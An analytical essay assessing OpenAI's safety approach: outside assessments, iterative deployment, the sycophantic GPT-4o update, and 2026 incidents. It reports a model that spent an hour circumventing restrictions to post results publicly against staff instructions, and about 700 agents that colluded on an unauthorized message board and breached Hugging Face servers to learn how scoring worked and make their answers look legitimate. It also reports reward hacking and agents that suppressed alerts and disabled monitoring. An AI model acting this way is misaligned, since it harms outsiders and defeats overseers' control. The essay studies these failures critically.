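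In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI offered outsiders a larger role. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, the first author of the 2024 white paper. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that Ahmad wants assessors to examine safety cases for training and internal use as well as for release. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. They would also test safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning some inside knowledge of how the system works.

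This means an assessor who finds no faults can still conclude that OpenAI's evidence does not support its claim, whereas a red teamer who finds none has little to report. The principles do less to limit AI companies' control. Companies would still get time to fix problems before publication, which is normal for security flaws, and could request redactions.

OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the laboratory is taking no payment and has editorial control of its report. However, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests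 for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will know where the gaps are.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI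 answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but thinks OpenAI picked credible assessors without being forced to. The terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo support both points. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

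OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord in September that requires each to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. An audit can cover much more than model testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for rigorous outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices.

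The government now expects outside scrutiny by a deadline, so OpenAI no longer decides entirely by itself whether to have any. But OpenAI still hires the auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits, and regulators can punish auditors who ignore them. The accord is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that it does not specify when the auditors must finish. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already presents the November assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts that, the deadline may not change the terms on which outsiders work at OpenAI.

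## Iterative deployment: releasing in steps and learning from use

Some faults get past both the capability thresholds and the red teamers, and OpenAI expects to find many of them once people use the models. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each model to make the next one safer.

### The argument

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore releases models to a gradually widening group, through services it runs itself, so that it can watch for misuse and respond. Outside developers had been using GPT-3 since June 2020, and about two years later OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from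 those it had feared most. The 2023 post also argues for gradual release because society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI added that it now expects AI to develop through a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. On this view, each model is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company used to picture AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. In that case, developers would learn little from today's models about the one that matters, and could only rehearse for it by treating weak models as dangerous.

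OpenAI calls testing before release essential and presents release as an addition to it. In effect, though, release takes the place of the exhaustive testing that nobody can do, and users do some of that testing after the model ships. A company that insisted on testing everything first could never ship a general-purpose model, because ten thousand trials without a failure are weak evidence about a billion uses of unknown kinds.

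This can be a reasonable trade, but it depends on four things:

- The early harms are limited and reversible.
- Somebody notices the failures.
- What OpenAI learns from one model applies to the next.
- OpenAI corrects a fault before it releases something more capable.

OpenAI accepts that some harms cannot be remedied, so its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against them in advance. For all other harms, the argument for iterative deployment depends on how sound these premises are.

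### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In its 2025 post, OpenAI uses GPT-2 as the example of "outsized caution". The language model, announced in February 2019, could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and the source code, but it let a few news outlets try a demo. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model.

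Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Brundage, OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and nobody based that caution on a belief in sudden jumps. The sequence of events supports Brundage, because OpenAI released a demo, then a partial model and then the full one, which is a staged release in the ordinary sense.

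OpenAI could say that the delay was unnecessary only because of what it learned by releasing the model in stages, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He adds that critics had wanted the full model published at once, when nobody knew what it would do. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, though it can switch off one that it runs on its own computers. Mowshowitz thinks a company that keeps this control can responsibly move much faster.

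Brundage also objects to the burden of proof in the 2025 post, reading it as treating worries as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger: "otherwise, just keep shipping". The post doesn't state such a rule, and elsewhere it says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. But it does offer a harmless release as evidence that the earlier caution was excessive. A company that reasons this way will become a little less cautious after every release that goes well, even though each success shows little about a much more capable model. Within two months, OpenAI had to decide what to do when its figures looked good but some of its experts were uneasy.

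### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update was meant to make ChatGPT more helpful but made it sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

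The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could hardly have corrected a product of this size much faster, and the correction came well before the next major model.

The harm from the update is harder to call limited. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update reached them in about a day. As an illustration, if one in 100,000 had made a serious mistake with the model's encouragement, that would be 5,000 people, though nobody has published a real rate. Restoring the old model couldn't undo what someone had said to a spouse or an employer over the weekend. Nearly seven weeks before the update, Hamza Chaudhry of the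 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had warned in Nolan's article that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it.

OpenAI had taken a small first step by testing the model on real users in an A/B test before the full release. The result was misleading because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which it believes probably helped make the model flatter users. Users' approval in the A/B test then helped to clear the model for release. Real use can reveal this kind of fault only if the company measures something other than whether users are pleased.

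It also helped that the flattery was obvious, because a subtler change might have gone unnoticed for months. At least eight US states have since sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They allege that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. If the states are right, some failures lasted far longer than a weekend and did harm that a rollback cannot undo.

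OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the metrics look good, and its September 2026 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. But staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. An ordinary test before release might have caught the problem, which weakens the episode as an argument for learning from use. OpenAI did learn from use how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

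### The long-running model and the premise of continuity

The failures of another model were harder to foresee. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that while some staff were using the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught.

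In one case, staff told the model to post some results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods. Many of its safeguards evaluated one action at a time, so they could miss a long series of actions that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

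OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the situations where the model had misbehaved. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

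OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The episode supports most of the argument, because few people had the model, somebody noticed the failures, and OpenAI acted before it widened access. The argument also requires lessons from testing to carry over to actual use. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in use, but the company gives no figures.

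However, these users were OpenAI's own staff, so the case supports starting with a small, closely watched group but is much weaker evidence about releasing a model to the public. Even here, OpenAI could not fully undo the disclosure. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, since the post disclosed a better way to train a small language model.

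The case also shows why steady progress can cause sudden problems. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A model that stops after 10 attempts will get through about 1% of the time, while one that makes 1,000 attempts will get through about 63% of the time. The second model is more persistent but no better at any single attempt, and testers who had watched only the first would have had little warning that the rate could rise so much.

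Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now but doesn't accept that progress will stay continuous. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has already made several jumps, plausibly including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, and that the most important ones are still to come. Mowshowitz fears that safety methods will stop working just as new abilities make failure far more dangerous, and expects the two to coincide because the new abilities would help cause the methods to fail. OpenAI would then have the greatest need for lessons from earlier models at a time when those lessons were least likely to apply.

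Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and that OpenAI's may differ a lot. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 post, which says that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. That position is sensible, but it means that a good record with one model can't prove that the next is safe.

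### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The next day it announced that other models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the two as separate incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, which was sensible because refusals hide what a model can do. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had kept internal, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.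 Iterative deployment limits harm by limiting who can use a model, but the research model harmed outsiders even though nobody outside OpenAI could use it.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered events from 26 June to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make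 their answers look legitimate.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. About a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. Staff traced the alert to agents using the board and decided that the test could continue. People at OpenAI had noticed part of the failure without recognizing how serious it was, which is little better for iterative deployment than missing it. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

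OpenAI found that it had also sometimes rewarded models during training for completing tasks by unintended means, including one that exploited a flaw to copy the answer. A company can learn from a model's mistakes only if it recognizes them, and OpenAI had been scoring some of them as successes.

*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same term on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests better and improved its monitoring, and in August it cited the incident as one reason for slowing its training. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a little over six weeks after finding the culprit. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal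 use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so it was evidently still finding weaknesses in its monitoring after releasing the more capable model.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". The June alert makes it harder for OpenAI to claim it had no warning, but it doesn't prove Bonta's claim about the company's culture.

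OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It has some support for this. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, and METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents may help OpenAI rebut the charge that it was unusually careless, but they don't help the case for iterative deployment, because they suggest that testing a capable model can be dangerous whoever does it. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data, so that developers can find the causes as well as fix the symptoms.

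### Models that OpenAI may hold back

OpenAI says in its 2025 post that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It might test such models only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the AI has developed. This partly answers Brundage, because OpenAI accepts that not releasing a model to the public may be the right decision. It also comes close to Mowshowitz's condition that iterative deployment is good only if a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI has since acted on the idea of limited access by restricting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

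But the 2025 post does not say how much evidence of danger OpenAI would need before holding a model back, so Brundage's question about the burden of proof remains open. Secure settings also offer less protection than they seemed to in 2025, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated. And a few hundred trusted users will find far fewer of a model's faults than hundreds of millions would. OpenAI would again have to depend mainly on laboratory tests for its most dangerous models, even though the limits of those tests were its original reason for learning from use.
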